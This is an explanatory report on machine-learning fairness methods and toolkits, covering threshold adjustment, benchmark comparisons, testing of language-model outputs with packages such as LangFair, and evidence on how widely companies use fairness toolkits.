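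Equalized odds requires both error rates to match across groups, but a single threshold for each group can usually equalise only one. The method may therefore have to choose at random between two thresholds for some applicants. Equal opportunity requires only equal true positive rates, so it does not need this randomness. Allowing a small gap between the groups' error rates under equalized odds can also make it unnecessary.

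### The levelling-down objection

In the random version of the correction, eight people in group A who would have repaid lose their loans. This helps no one in group B, because the bank could have approved the extra applicants there without changing its decisions for group A. In *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning*, Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down", a term from the philosophical debate about equality, and object to making one group worse off only so that two numbers match.

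The objection is strongest in medicine, where a hospital could equalise cancer detection by missing more cancers in the group for which its model works best. Mittelstadt and his co-authors trace the problem to the fairness metrics. Most measure only the gap between groups, so a method can score as well by harming the better-off group as by helping the other. They add that levelling down can stigmatise the group it is meant to help, and that it uses up public interest in algorithmic fairness without making anyone better off.

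The loss in A is no longer pointless if the bank has money for only 90 loans, because an extra loan in group B then means one fewer for someone else. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for this, since they object only to losses that do not cause the other group's gains. Hardt and colleagues defend equalized odds on different grounds. They argue that it makes poor predictions expensive for the bank, which then has a reason to collect better data on the group it predicts badly. In the loan example, however, the poor predictions also hurt the good borrowers in A who lose their loans.

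In *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) applied eight mitigation methods to 44 prediction tasks that use tabular data, such as credit and medical records. The disadvantaged groups usually gained. Depending on the method, their selection rate rose by a large amount in 37.5% to 84.4% of tasks, and their true positive rate in 21.9% to 87.5%. But the advantaged groups lost, with large falls in selection rate in 31.3% to 62.5% of tasks. The researchers call this pattern zero-sum and contrast it with the levelling down found in earlier studies of images and text, where mitigation made the advantaged group worse off without helping the disadvantaged one. A higher selection rate is not always a gain, though, since in lending some of the extra borrowers may default.

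Chen and colleagues then tried applying the best method only to the disadvantaged group. That group kept its gains, the other group lost nothing, and accuracy was about the same as when they applied the method to everyone. The overall selection rate was only one percentage point higher. So at least some of the losses in the advantaged groups were avoidable.

Mittelstadt and two colleagues propose replacing equal rates with minimum rates, such as a true positive rate of at least 70% in every group. In the loan example, this would leave A at 80% and require the bank to lower B's threshold until 28 of B's 40 good borrowers got loans. All three are on the team that built OxonFair, a toolkit that can enforce such rules. The user supplies a trained model, a set of records not used to train it, a measure to maximise (such as accuracy) and a constraint. OxonFair then searches combinations of thresholds,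 one for each group, and returns the best combination that meets the constraint.

OxonFair sets its thresholds on fresh records, so it largely avoids the problem of fitting the training data too closely. In the three tests in which Fairlearn's method left gaps of 7.5 to 11.8 points, OxonFair left gaps of 1.1 to 3.3, and accuracy was the same or at most two points lower. Its search for thresholds becomes much slower as groups are added. On the Adult data it took less than a second with four racial groups and 43 seconds with five, while Fairlearn took 28 and 47 seconds.

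The weakness of a minimum rate is that somebody has to choose it. The original loan model passes with a minimum of 60%, although it is twice as likely to refuse a good borrower in B as one in A. A minimum rate guarantees each group a certain standard but allows any gap between groups above it, so it makes sense to report the gap as well.

### The legal problem

With group thresholds, including those that enforce minimum rates, two people with the same score can get different decisions because of their sex or race. This is known in US law as disparate treatment. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 forbids employers to use different cut-off scores on employment tests for different races or sexes. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate on the same grounds, so a bank that openly set a lower threshold for one race would take a serious legal risk. European law also restricts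 direct discrimination, though it leaves some room for positive action.

One reply is that a shared threshold treats people alike only if the same score corresponds to the same repayment rate in each group. If people with a score of 0.5 repay 50% of the time in A and 60% in B, a lower threshold for B corrects an error in the scores. That argument doesn't apply to the loan example, where high-income applicants repay 80% of the time in both groups.

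Another option is to avoid using a person's group at decision time. Exponentiated gradient can do this, but the model then has to rely on other inputs that differ between groups, which can make it less accurate. OxonFair can use a second model to guess each person's group and choose the threshold based on that guess. This helps a firm that lacks group data, but it probably does not remove the legal problem, because the threshold still depends on a guess about the person's race or sex.

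### How the methods compare

When IBM launched AI Fairness 360 in 2018, Bellamy and colleagues compared all nine of its methods on Adult, German Credit and COMPAS. They used three types of model and four fairness metrics, and repeated each test with 25 random splits of the data. Reweighing and optimized pre-processing both made models fairer on the Adult data with little loss of accuracy. Reject option classification is a post-processing method that approves people from the disadvantaged group and refuses people from the advantaged group when they are close to the threshold. It improved fairness considerably but lost much more accuracy than those two methods. The two methods that aimed at equalized odds had little effect. On German Credit, the results varied so much between splits that they were hard to interpret.

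On this evidence, a practitioner who could change the data would have chosen pre-processing. Cruz and Hardt (2023) ran a much larger test and reached a different conclusion in *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness*. They trained 11,000 models on six datasets, mainly the newer US census data, with 50 different settings for each method.

They argue that earlier comparisons had two flaws. Researchers usually required post-processing to make error rates exactly equal but let other methods leave a small gap, which sacrifices less accuracy. Researchers also compared methods built on different underlying models, so a method could look good only because its model was more accurate to begin with.

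To remove the second flaw, Cruz and Hardt used a step they call "unprocessing". For each model, including those trained with a fairness method, they chose the group thresholds that gave the highest accuracy, without regard to fairness. This showed how good the model's scores were. For the model with the best scores, they then set new group thresholds to reduce the gap in error rates, allowing gaps of various sizes.

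On every dataset, this one model with adjusted thresholds matched or beat all the others at every level of fairness, within the margin of error. Learning fair representations, a pre-processing method from AI Fairness 360, could make error rates nearly equal across groups, but accuracy fell sharply. Exponentiated gradient did better, though it took about ten times as long to train as an ordinary model.

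Hardt was testing a method he had helped to invent, but the code is public and the result agrees with a proof by him and his earlier co-authors that adjusting thresholds is close to optimal if the scores are close to the best possible. In-processing and pre-processing can still be useful, since the model with the best scores came from a fairness method on three of the five census tasks. The study covers only tabular data and equalized odds, and its approach requires knowing people's groups at decision time.

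*Bias Begins with Data*, which introduced the FairGround collection, contains the broadest recent comparison. It applied seven methods to 136 combinations of dataset and protected attribute, training 5,440 models. A method often changed the results by no more than 0.01, and where fairness improved more than that, accuracy often fell. Learning fair representations, grid search and adversarial debiasing tended to rank well, but rankings varied greatly between datasets and no method was consistently best. Learning fair representations sometimes failed to produce a usable model.

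These results seem to contradict those of Cruz and Hardt because the two studies tested different things. The FairGround researchers applied post-processing to a simple logistic regression and did not look for the best underlying model. Their results show what a practitioner may get from applying each method in a standard way, while Cruz and Hardt show what is possible after careful tuning. The FairGround researchers call their results illustrative. Some of the changes in rank may also be due to chance, since *From Fragile to Certified* (2025) reports that fairness measures can vary widely between samples from the same dataset.

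Studies of other kinds of data also favour starting with a strong ordinary model. Tan, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *Benchmarking Bias Mitigation Toward Fairness Without Harm from Vision to LVLMs*, tested a dozen methods, including OxonFair, on seven image datasets. Most did not clearly beat a carefully tuned ordinary model. The most reliable improvement came from data augmentation, which trains the model on altered copies of the images and often raised both fairness and accuracy. *Where to Intervene?* (2026) found that post-processing was more reliable than the alternatives on artificial data that imitate real records while protecting privacy. *LLMs Are Not a Silver Bullet* (2026) compared the standard methods with attempts to make language models predict fairly from data in tables, and found that the standard methods consistently did better.

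### When threshold adjustment goes wrong

A toolkit's default settings may not work well even when its methods do well in a benchmark. Narla (2026), in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm*, applied Fairlearn's ThresholdOptimizer to data on lending, criminal justice, education, health and other fields. The correction narrowed the gap in selection rates between groups in nine of the 14 cases where the original gap was more than 20 percentage points. It widened the gap in three of the four cases where the original gap was below five points.

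The five failures among the large gaps had two causes. Four came from tiny groups, such as a single Native American defendant in the COMPAS test data. When Narla left out groups with fewer than 30 people, the correction narrowed all four gaps. In the fifth case, the software had set its thresholds on the same records used to train the model, as Fairlearn's documented examples do. The gap between male and female students grew from 24 to 36 points, but fell to less than one point with thresholds set on separate records. Delaney and colleagues had found the same weakness in exponentiated gradient, so keeping some records aside for the correction seems sound advice for any of these methods.

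A model with only a small gap between groups has little to gain from mitigation, and random variation can easily make it worse. But the evidence for a general rule is thin, because two of the three failures came from one dataset of farm loans, in which the groups were types of business.

In Narla's most striking example, which concerns loans to individuals, the original model predicted default for people in the lowest income quarter 2.8 times as often as for those in the highest. The correction brought the ratio to 0.97, but it did so by raising the share of predicted defaults from under 4% to about 40% in every income quarter, twice the actual default rate. A bank that followed these predictions would refuse many more people in every group, including the group the correction was meant to help. The fairness constraint may not be the only cause, because Narla also told the software to maximise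 balanced accuracy (the average of the true positive and true negative rates) instead of ordinary accuracy. A table of selection rates by group would have shown the increase, which the ratio alone does not.

### Whether the gains survive a change of population

Amsterdam's correction failed on new applicants, and the methods in this section can fail the same way. How well a correction lasts depends partly on the metric. Suppose the bank has equalised its error rates and approves 66.7% of good borrowers and 25% of defaulters in each group. A recession then cuts the share of group B who would repay from 40% to 20%.

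| Group B | Before the recession | After the recession |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| False positive rate | 25% | 25% |
| Selection rate | 41.7% | 33.3% |
| Precision | 64% | 40% |

The model still satisfies equalized odds, because the bank approves good borrowers and defaulters at the same rates as before and only their numbers have changed. But the gap in selection rates between A and B grows from 8 to 17 percentage points, and three in five loans to group B now go bad. *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) gives a general proof that some fairness criteria still hold exactly after such a change, while others drift even though the model stays the same.

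An experiment in *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (2026) fits this pattern. It trained models on data in which the groups had equal base rates and tested them on data in which the base rates differed. The gap in selection rates grew from 0.02 to 0.19 in models trained for demographic parity, while the gap in error rates stayed small in models trained for equalized odds, at 0.05 before and 0.03 after.

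This protection depends on the strong assumption that the model's scores for good borrowers and for defaulters in each group stay the same. A recession would probably break that assumption. If many people in B lose income but keep repaying their loans, the model will refuse more of them, and the group's true positive rate will fall. Equalized odds is therefore robust to one kind of change, but no metric is robust to every kind.

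A bank can deal with this by measuring the gap repeatedly. Narla proposes a monitor that adds up every excess over a limit of 10 percentage points and raises an alarm when the total becomes too large. In a test on 21 corrected models, it flagged nine almost at once, because the correction had never brought them within the limit. Narla simulated the later changes in population, so the test gives little evidence of how quickly real corrections fail. The monitor tracks only selection rates, which a bank can calculate as soon as it makes decisions. To monitor equalized odds, the bank would have to wait until its borrowers had repaid or defaulted, and even then it would have no outcomes for the people it refused.

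## Toolkits for testing language models

The toolkits described so far mostly compare decisions, such as whether a bank approves a loan. If a bank uses a language model to sort applicants into "approve" and "refuse", it can test the answers with AI Fairness 360 or Fairlearn, as it would test any other classifier. But companies also use language models to write open text, such as a summary of an applicant's phone call with the bank, and the older packages are of little use for testing that text.

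Open text usually has no correct answer to count errors against. A phone call has many acceptable summaries, so a model that summarises calls has no false positive rate. Text can also be unfair without containing any decision. *Bias Ahead* (2026), a paper on prompts that tend to produce biased answers, lists tone, framing and omissions as forms of unfairness that standard metrics miss. A summary might call a man "confident" and a woman who spoke the same way "demanding".

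It may also be unclear which groups a model's output affects. A summary could harm the applicant it describes, but a chatbot's answer could harm the person who asked the question or a group the answer mentions. According to *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025), it is hard to tell who gains or loses from a piece of text, and the same prompt can produce different text each time.

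### How LangFair works

Staff at CVS Health, a US healthcare company, developed LangFair, an open-source Python package for testing a language model in a particular application. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *LangFair* that a test misrepresents a system's performance if it leaves out the prompts the system really uses. The package needs only the model's answers, so a company can also test a model that runs on another firm's computers.

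A bank that wanted to test its call summaries would go through four steps:

1. The bank draws a sample of prompts from the application, for example 1,000 call transcripts, each with the instruction to summarise it.
2. LangFair sends each prompt to the model several times, because the answers vary. The package's example code asks for 25 answers per prompt.
3. LangFair searches the prompts for words that refer to a group, such as "he" or "father". Where it finds any, it makes paired prompts that differ only in those words, and collects answers to both.
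4. LangFair scores the answers for toxicity, stereotypes and differences within pairs.

LangFair measures toxicity with a classifier that scores each answer from 0 to 1. The "toxic fraction" is the share of answers that score at least 0.5, and the "stereotype fraction" works the same way with a different classifier. LangFair can also measure how often stereotyped words appear together with words for men and words for women. The toxic and stereotype fractions describe all the answers together, so unlike most metrics in the older packages, they do not compare groups.

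The paired prompts do compare groups. Bouchard (2024), in *Bring Your Own Prompts*, adapts several measures of text similarity for this purpose. One of them simplifies to:

similarity = 2 × L / (n₁ + n₂)

Here n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of words in the two answers, and L is the length of the longest series of words that appears in both answers in the same order, even if other words come in between. LangFair averages the result over all pairs.

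In Bouchard's example, the prompts ask what "he" or "she" did next, and the answers are "then he drove his car to work" and "then she drove her car to work". Five of the seven words in each answer match (then, drove, car, to, work), so the similarity is 10/14, or 0.71, even though the answers are equivalent. Bouchard therefore advises users to mask the group words first, which in effect replaces words such as "he" and "she" with the same placeholder. All seven words then match, and the similarity is 1.

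The measure compares wording, which is only a rough guide to fairness. With the pronouns masked, "he should apply for the senior role" and "she should apply for the junior role" have a similarity of 0.86. "She is a skilled surgeon" and "he works as an excellent surgeon" have a similarity of only 0.36. LangFair can also compare the answers' tone, or use a language model to compare their meaning.

Low similarity is hard to interpret if a model's answers vary anyway. In Bouchard's tests, paired answers had an average similarity in meaning of about 0.9 when the models summarised conversations, but only 0.51 to 0.57 for open-ended prompts such as "The man should work as a...". Bouchard takes the low scores as a sign that the models respond differently to different groups, but an open-ended sentence could have many endings even if the prompt never changed, while two summaries of the same conversation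 are bound to be alike. The tone of the open-ended answers was also almost the same for both groups.

A tester can also compare several answers to the same prompt to see how much they vary by chance. *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System* (2026) used this kind of baseline to test 18 models that assess call-centre staff from transcripts. It treated a difference between groups as evidence of unfairness only if it was larger than the model's ordinary random variation.

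LangFair has word lists for gender and for race or ethnicity, and users can add their own. Bouchard acknowledges that some attributes, such as age and disability, are hard to reduce to a list of words. A prompt that contains none of the listed words can still suggest a person's group through a name or dialect.

Whether paired answers should match depends on the application. Bouchard offers a decision tree for choosing metrics, inspired by the one in Aequitas. The tree leads to the paired metrics for careers advice, which should be the same for male and female students. It leaves those metrics out for medical advice, which may properly differ by sex, for example on disease screening.

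### Packages with fixed tests

Other packages come with their own test questions. LangTest, from the software company John Snow Labs, can generate and run more than 50 types of test, covering accuracy, robustness and fairness. In one example from John Snow Labs, a model rates the tone of "The company's CEO is British" as neutral but "The company's CEO is Syrian" as negative. According to PyPI, the main index of Python packages, users can also run LangTest with public datasets such as StereoSet, which covers stereotypes about gender, profession and race.

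*DecodingTrust* (2023) assessed the trustworthiness of OpenAI's GPT models. It tested for stereotypes by prompting the models to agree or disagree with opinions about groups. Giskard, an open-source library from a French company of the same name, can generate test prompts from a description of the application, which places it between fixed tests and LangFair's approach.

Fixed tests save users from collecting prompts and let people compare models on the same questions. Developers of leading models also use them. Anthropic and Google tested earlier models with BBQ, a set of multiple-choice questions about social groups, and OpenAI mentions it in its report on GPT-5.

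However, the test questions can be very unlike those that users ask. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) points out that few users would ask a model to guess whether an unnamed girl or boy is better at maths. *Adaptive Generation of Bias-Eliciting Questions for LLMs* (2025) adds that tests built from sentence templates make it hard to tell whether a model merely recognises a stereotype or acts on it.

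### Whether fixed tests predict behaviour in use

Lum and colleagues compared fixed tests on gender and occupation with three more realistic tasks. The models wrote bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a certain job, descriptions of imaginary users of a product, and short texts for people learning English. Of the three Llama 2 models in the study, the medium-sized one was the least biased on all the fixed tests. On the realistic tasks, each scored on three measures of bias, it was the least biased in only two of nine comparisons, when chance alone would give three on average.

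Results also differed between the realistic tasks, so even a good test on bedtime stories would have been little help in predicting results on the English lessons. The study covered only seven models, all now outdated.

Two other studies found similar inconsistencies. *Social Bias Benchmark for Generation* (Jin, Kang and colleagues, 2025) turned BBQ's questions into story openings in English and Korean and asked ten models to continue them. The results were inconsistent with those from the multiple-choice version. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (Berrayana, Rooney and colleagues, 2025), from IBM Research, found that widely used methods of measuring bias ranked the same models differently.

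A revised version of Bouchard's paper reports tests of five models from 2024 and 2025 on five sets of prompts, with about 25,000 answers from each model on each set. For two of those sets, the table gives the share of answers that LangFair's classifier marked as stereotyped.

| Model | DecodingTrust's stereotype prompts | Summaries of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 10.7% | 8.9% |
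| GPT-4o | 11.8% | 8.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 23.0% | 5.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 24.6% | 7.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.4% | 8.3% |

A company that used the DecodingTrust prompts to choose a model for summaries would have picked Gemini 2.5 Pro, which tied with GPT-4o for the most stereotypes in that task. The differences between the models' summaries are small, though, and five models are too few to show how often such reversals happen.

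Toxicity depended even more on the prompts. When the prompts were chosen to provoke toxic text, 18% of GPT-4o's answers were toxic, but almost none of its summaries were. Bouchard concludes that results consistently vary more between sets of prompts than between models, but some of the figures contradict this. On the provocative prompts, the toxic share ranged from 18% for GPT-4o to 65% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a wider range than GPT-4o had across all five sets of prompts.

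Even the type of document a model is asked to write can change the result of a fairness test. Vladimirova, Franceschi and Issenhuth (2026), in *Position*, had a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, write about Christian and Muslim men and women in four occupations. When it continued stories, more than 5% of its answers about each of the four groups contained stereotyped words. When it wrote personnel memos, the rate was at most 5% for every group. Whether an auditor flagged the model would therefore have depended on which type of document they tested. The experiment counted keywords in the output of one model, so it illustrates the problem but doesn't show how common it is.

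LangFair's results are equally sensitive to the choice of prompts, but its users can choose prompts from their own application. This is harder for a public chatbot because nobody knows in advance what people will ask, and Bouchard recommends monitoring the chatbot's answers during use. The test should also use the same settings as the final product. *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) found that a model's fairness can change when users adjust the settings that control how randomly it chooses words.

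### Errors in the scoring

LangFair relies on other models to score toxicity, stereotypes and tone, and these models make mistakes. Bouchard warns that toxicity classifiers are more likely to wrongly flag text that mentions minority groups.

Suppose 1% of a model's answers about each of two groups are toxic, and the classifier catches 90% of those toxic answers. It also wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers about the first group and 5% of those about the second. The measured rates are then 2.9% and 5.9%, so the model seems to produce toxic answers about the second group twice as often, although the true rates are equal.

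Bouchard read the answers with the highest and lowest scores, along with borderline cases, and found no systematic failures, but the paper does not report how often the classifiers were wrong. Users can check this for their own application by having people label a sample of answers and comparing the labels with the scores.

Leaving refusals out of an audit can also distort its results. Vladimirova and colleagues report that many audits treat a refusal as missing data, although earlier research found that models refuse more often for some genders, nationalities and religions than for others. A model that refused every request to write about one group would produce no toxic text about it, and could look fairer than a model that answered.

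### Which packages offer mitigation

LangFair and DecodingTrust measure problems but do not correct them. Bouchard sees measurement as a first step that can guide remedies, such as software that automatically rewrites risky prompts.

LangTest can generate extra training data, which John Snow Labs says can sometimes improve a model that fails its tests, especially tests of robustness. According to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of langtest*, version 2.6.0 added "de-biasing" to this process. *FairLangProc* (Pérez-Peralta, Benítez-Peña and Lillo, 2025) presents a package of datasets, metrics and mitigation methods that is closer in design to AI Fairness 360. The package works with Hugging Face's transformers, a popular library for running language models. However, a company that can only send prompts to someone else's model can't use methods that change the model's training.

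### What practitioners say

Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who tested language-model systems for harms such as stereotyping. All 12 had run into problems that kept them from using publicly available tests, and no more than two of them used the same test. Five said they could not find any useful public test.

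All the interviewees had rejected tests that did not suit their product. One needed workplace scenarios instead of casual chat. Half were uncomfortable with public datasets because the questions might have been in a model's training data. Some doubted that the tests measured what they were supposed to. One examined a dataset for measuring gender bias and found that many of the examples merely contained words about gender.

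LangFair addresses some of these complaints because it uses a company's own prompts, which suit the company's product and are less likely to be in a model's training data. Practitioners also complain that they often cannot tell what a score means, and LangFair does not help with this. One interviewee said "you end up with a number" and must then decide when it becomes a problem. Bouchard sets no pass marks and advises users to agree on them with experts and the people affected.

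Some obstacles had little to do with the quality of the tests. One interviewee's company wanted about 30 cases that a system must always pass before release, and it was unclear how to reduce a large benchmark to so few. Other interviewees could not share customers' data with outside tools or lacked the time to look for existing tests.

The sample probably overrepresents people who had difficulties. The researchers emailed 73 practitioners they did not know, and only one of them gave an interview. But other studies report related problems. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) interviewed 22 practitioners who work on various kinds of AI systems and found that they struggle to interpret and apply definitions of fairness. *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry* (Deng, Balayn and colleagues, 2026), a review of industry studies, reports that generative models make it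 harder to define a fair output and that standard fairness libraries offer almost no support for testing whole conversations.

LangFair tests only single exchanges, and *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* found that the results of such tests may not hold in longer conversations. A chatbot might answer each question acceptably on its own but adopt a user's prejudice after several turns. *Fairness Evaluation and Inference Level Mitigation in LLMs* (2025) measures the share of biased answers at each turn to show whether bias builds up. It uses other language models to judge the answers, so a tester would also have to check those judgements for errors.

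## How widely companies use fairness toolkits

There is no reliable count of the companies that use fairness toolkits. The available evidence concerns whether people are interested in a package, whether anyone still maintains it, and whether firms use it routinely. A package can do well on only some of these. AI Fairness 360, for example, attracts more interest than Fairlearn, but its developers have released much less new code in recent years.

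### Stars and downloads

GitHub, the website that hosts most open-source software, lets users "star" a project to bookmark or endorse it, and "fork" it to make a copy they can change. The page *github.com/Trusted-AI/AIF360* on ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source packages, lists 2,679 stars and 893 forks for IBM's toolkit. The index recorded 2,058 stars and 452 forks for Fairlearn in May 2025. These counts are weak evidence of use in companies, because students can also star packages and companies can run them without visiting GitHub.

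Downloads are a closer measure of use, but automated systems account for many of them. Cloudsmith's *aif360* page lists 8,384 downloads a week for AI Fairness 360. Many firms test their software on servers that reinstall every package before each test. A server that did this 50 times a day would add 350 downloads a week, so 24 such servers could produce the whole total. The count can also understate use, because a firm that keeps its own copy of a package may download it once and use it for years. The same page lists only 14 other projects that depend on the toolkit.

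Interest has also moved between packages. *What Makes a Fairness Tool Project Sustainable in Open Source?* (Mim, Vares and colleagues, 2025) tracked GitHub stars from 2019 to 2024. AI Fairness 360 and Fairlearn gained stars steadily. Google's What-If Tool was popular at first and then faded, while newer projects that deal with language models, such as Giskard and DecodingTrust, grew quickly. By the end of the period, Giskard had more stars than any other fairness project in the study.

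### How many projects are still maintained

Mim, Vares and their co-authors also found that companies had produced 43% of the projects, universities 40% and individuals 17%. They classed 32.2% of the projects as active and 62.7% as inactive. The owners of the other 5.1% had archived them, making the code read-only. According to the abstract, 53% of the projects became inactive within their first three years.

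The exact percentages are uncertain. The paper gives the number of projects as 50 in one place, 61 in others and 62 in another, and the shares for active, inactive and archived projects fit a total of 59. A classifier trained on 1,003 projects from an earlier study assigned each project's status. It used features such as the number of contributors and commits (saved changes to the code), so it may have mislabelled some of the fairness projects.

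A simpler rule gives much the same result. Mim, Zohra and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Fairness Interventions in Open Source Projects*, counted a project as active if it had a commit within the past year, and 32% of 62 projects met this test. The two papers draw on largely the same list of projects, so their results don't independently confirm each other. Mim (2025), in *Exploring the Landscape of Fairness Interventions in Software Engineering*, reports that 14 of the 62 came from an earlier catalogue and the other 48 from keyword searches on GitHub. The searches kept only the top ten results for each keyword, so they probably missed obscure projects. Neither paper compares these projects with other research software, which people also often abandon.

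An inactive package may still work, but it becomes harder to use as the software around it changes. For example, most data analysis in Python depends on a library called NumPy, whose developers removed an old name for a type of number. Any package that still used the name could crash with newer versions. SourceForge's *AIF360 v0.6.1 Release Notes* (2024) include a fix for this problem. If no one maintains a toolkit, a company has to fix the code itself or keep running old versions of the software the toolkit depends on.

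That release dates from April 2024 and was still the latest about two years later. ecosyste.ms also shows 210 open issues (unresolved bug reports and requests) for AI Fairness 360 and no new code for more than a year. Fairlearn has had four releases since April 2024, according to piwheels' *fairlearn* page. The most recent, version 0.14.0, came out on 7 June 2026.

| | AI Fairness 360 | Fairlearn |
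|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars | 2,679 | 2,058 (May 2025) |
| Forks | 893 | 452 (May 2025) |
| Latest release | 0.6.1 (April 2024) | 0.14.0 (June 2026) |

Aequitas was also among the active projects in 2024, when its developers added mitigation methods, although they took more than 200 days on average to resolve an issue. The last packaged release of the What-If Tool dates from 2021. Mim, Zohra and their co-authors found that all the active projects were for Python or R, and LinkedIn's LiFT is written in Scala, so it was probably inactive by 2024.

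Company backing seems to help a project survive. The most active projects mostly came from industry. Microsoft's Responsible AI Toolbox, for example, accepted 637 sets of proposed changes in 2022. Active projects also had about 14 more contributors on average than inactive ones, so they were less likely to depend on one person's free time.

### What practitioners say about use at work

Researchers can learn whether companies routinely use toolkits only by asking or watching their employees. A 2026 review by Deng and colleagues covers 161 such studies, published up to August 2025. The studies deal with "responsible AI", which includes privacy, transparency and safety as well as fairness. Before 2022, practitioners consistently had little familiarity with Fairlearn, AI Fairness 360 or the What-If Tool, and many had never heard of such packages. Since 2023, studies have reported that practitioners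 audit products with toolkits and adapt the toolkits to their own workflows.

The review cites five studies for this change, and related research supports it. Smith and colleagues found that many AI fairness specialists had set up regular testing procedures. Voria and colleagues found that testing had become "habitual" for some developers, especially where employers helped them learn to use toolkits. Vaast interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023, which makes the comparison over time more convincing. The practitioners thought that people around them had come to take AI ethics more seriously, but this doesn't show that anyone had installed a toolkit.

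Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, and Fairlearn began at Microsoft. One of them, Hanna Wallach, co-wrote the paper that Fairlearn grew out of. All nine had published studies that met the review's criteria, so they were partly summarising their own work. They report many problems with toolkits, so they were probably not trying to promote them. Still, their finding of wider use needs checking against other people's research.

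Two interview studies from 2025 are much less encouraging. For *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle*, Boufaied, Nguyen and De Souza Santos (2025) interviewed 26 people who worked on AI projects in 23 countries. Only three described using explicit fairness metrics. Twelve reported little or no evaluation of fairness, and 11 relied on ordinary performance measures such as accuracy. One participant considered a model fair if its accuracy was above 80%.

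Only one interviewee, a data science manager in North America, was quoted as using Fairlearn. Another mentioned open-source libraries "like those from IBM and Microsoft" as a way to deal with unbalanced data. Eleven interviewees had no particular method for making a model fairer, and some of them just looked at the data.

The other study, *Software Fairness Testing in Practice*, is based on interviews in June and July 2024 with 22 people from four projects at one South American software company with 1,200 employees. The teams looked for unfairness. Those working on image recognition, for instance, tested their software on people with different skin tones and tried to collect photographs that reflected Brazil's ethnic mix. But the teams mostly improvised their methods, and several complained that they lacked suitable tools and metrics.

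### Why the studies disagree

Part of the explanation is whom the researchers interviewed. Some of the evidence in the review comes from fairness specialists. Boufaied and her co-authors left the word "fairness" out of their invitations to avoid attracting only people who already cared about it.

Two researchers can describe their interviews accurately and still disagree about whether a company uses fairness toolkits, because they spoke to different people. Suppose a company has 200 people who build models and four specialists who run Fairlearn on its most sensitive products. A researcher who interviews the specialists will report routine use. Another who interviews 20 people chosen at random from all 204 has about a two-in-three chance of meeting none of the specialists, and may conclude that the company does not use toolkits.

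The participants also did different kinds of work. Those in the two 2025 studies built systems for translating sign language, recognising faces, analysing satellite images and predicting traffic. The standard packages mainly compare decisions about people described in tabular data. A developer of traffic forecasts may have no use for them, and that developer's answer is little evidence of whether banks or insurers use them. At least nine of the 26 people Boufaied and colleagues interviewed were researchers or academics by job title, although all had practical experience of AI projects.

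The findings may also differ because of location. Only nine of the 161 studies in the review included participants from Asia, and most of the research comes from the United States and Europe. Boufaied and her co-authors spoke to people in Pakistan, Sri Lanka, Ecuador, Algeria and many other countries. If large American companies adopted toolkits first, both sets of findings could be right.

The wording of the questions could also have affected the answers. Interviewers at the South American company asked how people found and managed bias, and the interviews lasted only 15 to 25 minutes. Someone who had once used a toolkit might not have thought to mention it. But an interviewer who asks about toolkits by name may get a "yes" from someone who tried one only briefly.

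Toolkit use has probably grown among specialists and in larger companies, but most people who build AI systems probably still work without one. None of this research supports a percentage estimate for either group. The interview studies in the review had 27 participants on average, and researchers chose them for what they could explain rather than to represent the industry.

### What companies have put into operation

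*Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems* (Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi, 2019) describes one of the best-documented uses of a fairness method in a commercial product. Recruiters search for candidates on LinkedIn, which ranks the results. LinkedIn added a step that reorders them so that the proportions of men and women near the top resemble those among all the candidates who match the search.

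LinkedIn compared the new ranking with the old one on live searches. The number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, and the company saw no effect on its business measures, so it introduced the new ranking for all users of its recruiting product worldwide. It did this before releasing LiFT in 2020. AI Fairness 360 later included a version of LinkedIn's reordering method.

In December 2020 Amazon added fairness checks to SageMaker, a cloud service that its customers already used to build and run machine-learning models. The added tool, Clarify, can measure differences between groups in the training data and in a model's predictions, and can keep measuring them once the model is in use. *Amazon SageMaker Clarify* (Hardt et al., 2021) describes two customers' experiences with the tool. These examples show that companies have used it, but not how many SageMaker customers turn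 the fairness checks on.

Such a service is easier to adopt because a team that already trains its models in SageMaker has no separate package to install. Download counts for open-source toolkits miss the fairness testing that companies do through such services.

Companies may also start with a public toolkit and later replace parts of it. Oracle maintains its own fairness package. According to the package's *Release Notes* (2025), Oracle's developers replaced some code from AI Fairness 360 in April 2024 and, in the same release, changed their mitigation method to avoid levelling down. In March 2025 they added a test of whether a language model writes more toxic text about some groups than others. The notes show that Oracle continues to develop the package, but not how often its own teams or its customers use it.

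### Time, managers and customers

Almost all of these studies mention lack of time. A team that tests for fairness has to find data on protected attributes, choose a metric and investigate any gap, often just before a release. In the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, 16 of the 26 participants left fairness out of decisions about performance, usability and deadlines, six treated it as negotiable, and four treated it as a core value. One participant who put product features first called fairness "a cherry on top of the cake".

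Managers can change this by making fairness a requirement. The data science manager who used Fairlearn put fairness on the agenda of the team's planning meetings and recorded the work in the same software as its other tasks, but said that fairness still lost priority unless it was an explicit product requirement.

More than 120 of the 161 studies in the review report that companies give responsible AI less priority than other development work. Engineers who could run fairness tests often have to work on the main product instead, and senior staff resist checks that would delay a launch. Start-ups struggle most because they have less money and fewer specialists. A free toolkit removes the cost of writing the code, but the company still has to pay for the staff time needed to use it.

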